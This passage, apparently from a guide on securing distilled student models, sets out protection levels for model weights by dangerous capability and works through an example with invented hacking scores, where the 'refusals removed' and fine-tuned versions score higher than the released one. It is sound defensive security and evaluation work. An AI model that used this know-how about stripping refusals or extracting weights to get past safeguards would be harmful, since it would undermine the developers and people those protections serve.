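| Above a threshold, but clearly worse than a downloadable model at the same dangerous tasks | Ordinary commercial protection | The developer's servers; elsewhere only after a separate review | The final version only |
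| Above a threshold and not clearly worse than any downloadable model | The same level as a teacher with those capabilities | An enclave, with a cap set for the student's compressed size | Only to another enclave, with two people's approval |
| Unclear | The teacher's level until further tests settle it | The teacher's enclave | None |

Ordinary commercial protection might mean SL2 or SL3 for a student on the developer's own servers, depending on how much rivals would value it. In every row, the developer should sign the approved file and check it wherever it runs, because even a harmless student can be sabotaged. The second row calls for a separate review because a downloadable model reduces the extra harm from theft but doesn't make the student's own service safe to use.

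### One student below the threshold and one above

In this example, which uses invented scores, a developer sets its hacking threshold at 50% on a private test, with a safety margin of 10 points, so any student that scores above 40% after strengthening counts as dangerous. The best open model scores 45% after the same treatment. The developer has distilled one teacher into an 8-billion-weight student for phones and a 30-billion-weight student that writes software.

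| Version tested | Phone student | Software student |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 4% | 34% |
| Refusals removed | 6% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned, with tools and long reasoning | 15% | 62% |

The phone student stays far below the threshold even in its most dangerous form, and the open model is three times as good. If the student also passes the biology tests and any others the developer uses, the developer can put it on phones. The student is a 4 GB file at 4 bits per weight, and the developer should expect people to extract it. The phones should accept only signed updates, so that nobody can replace the student with a corrupted version.

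Even if this student is released, its earlier checkpoints and transfer set should not be. An earlier checkpoint might be less cautious, and the transfer set might contain the teacher's full reasoning about subjects that the student was too small to learn.

The software student would pass if the developer tested only the released version, which scores six points below the threshold. The strengthened version scores 62%, well above both the threshold and the open model's score. A thief would gain something they couldn't download, so this student needs the same protection as a teacher with that ability. It also needs a much lower egress cap because it is smaller.

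Under the SL5 draft, the developer could use this student only inside its isolated network. A developer that follows less strict rules and already serves the teacher to customers could serve the student under the same access controls, but should keep the student off customers' machines. The developer could also try to make a safer version by filtering the transfer set or distilling from a teacher that has unlearned hacking. The new version would need the same tests, including an attempt to restore the missing skill.

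If a downloadable model later scores 75% after the same treatment, the developer can reconsider whether to keep the software student secret. The developer would first have to check that the open model is also better than the student at every other dangerous skill on which the student exceeds a threshold. The teacher might still be far more capable than the open model, in which case it would have to stay in its enclave after the student was moved out.
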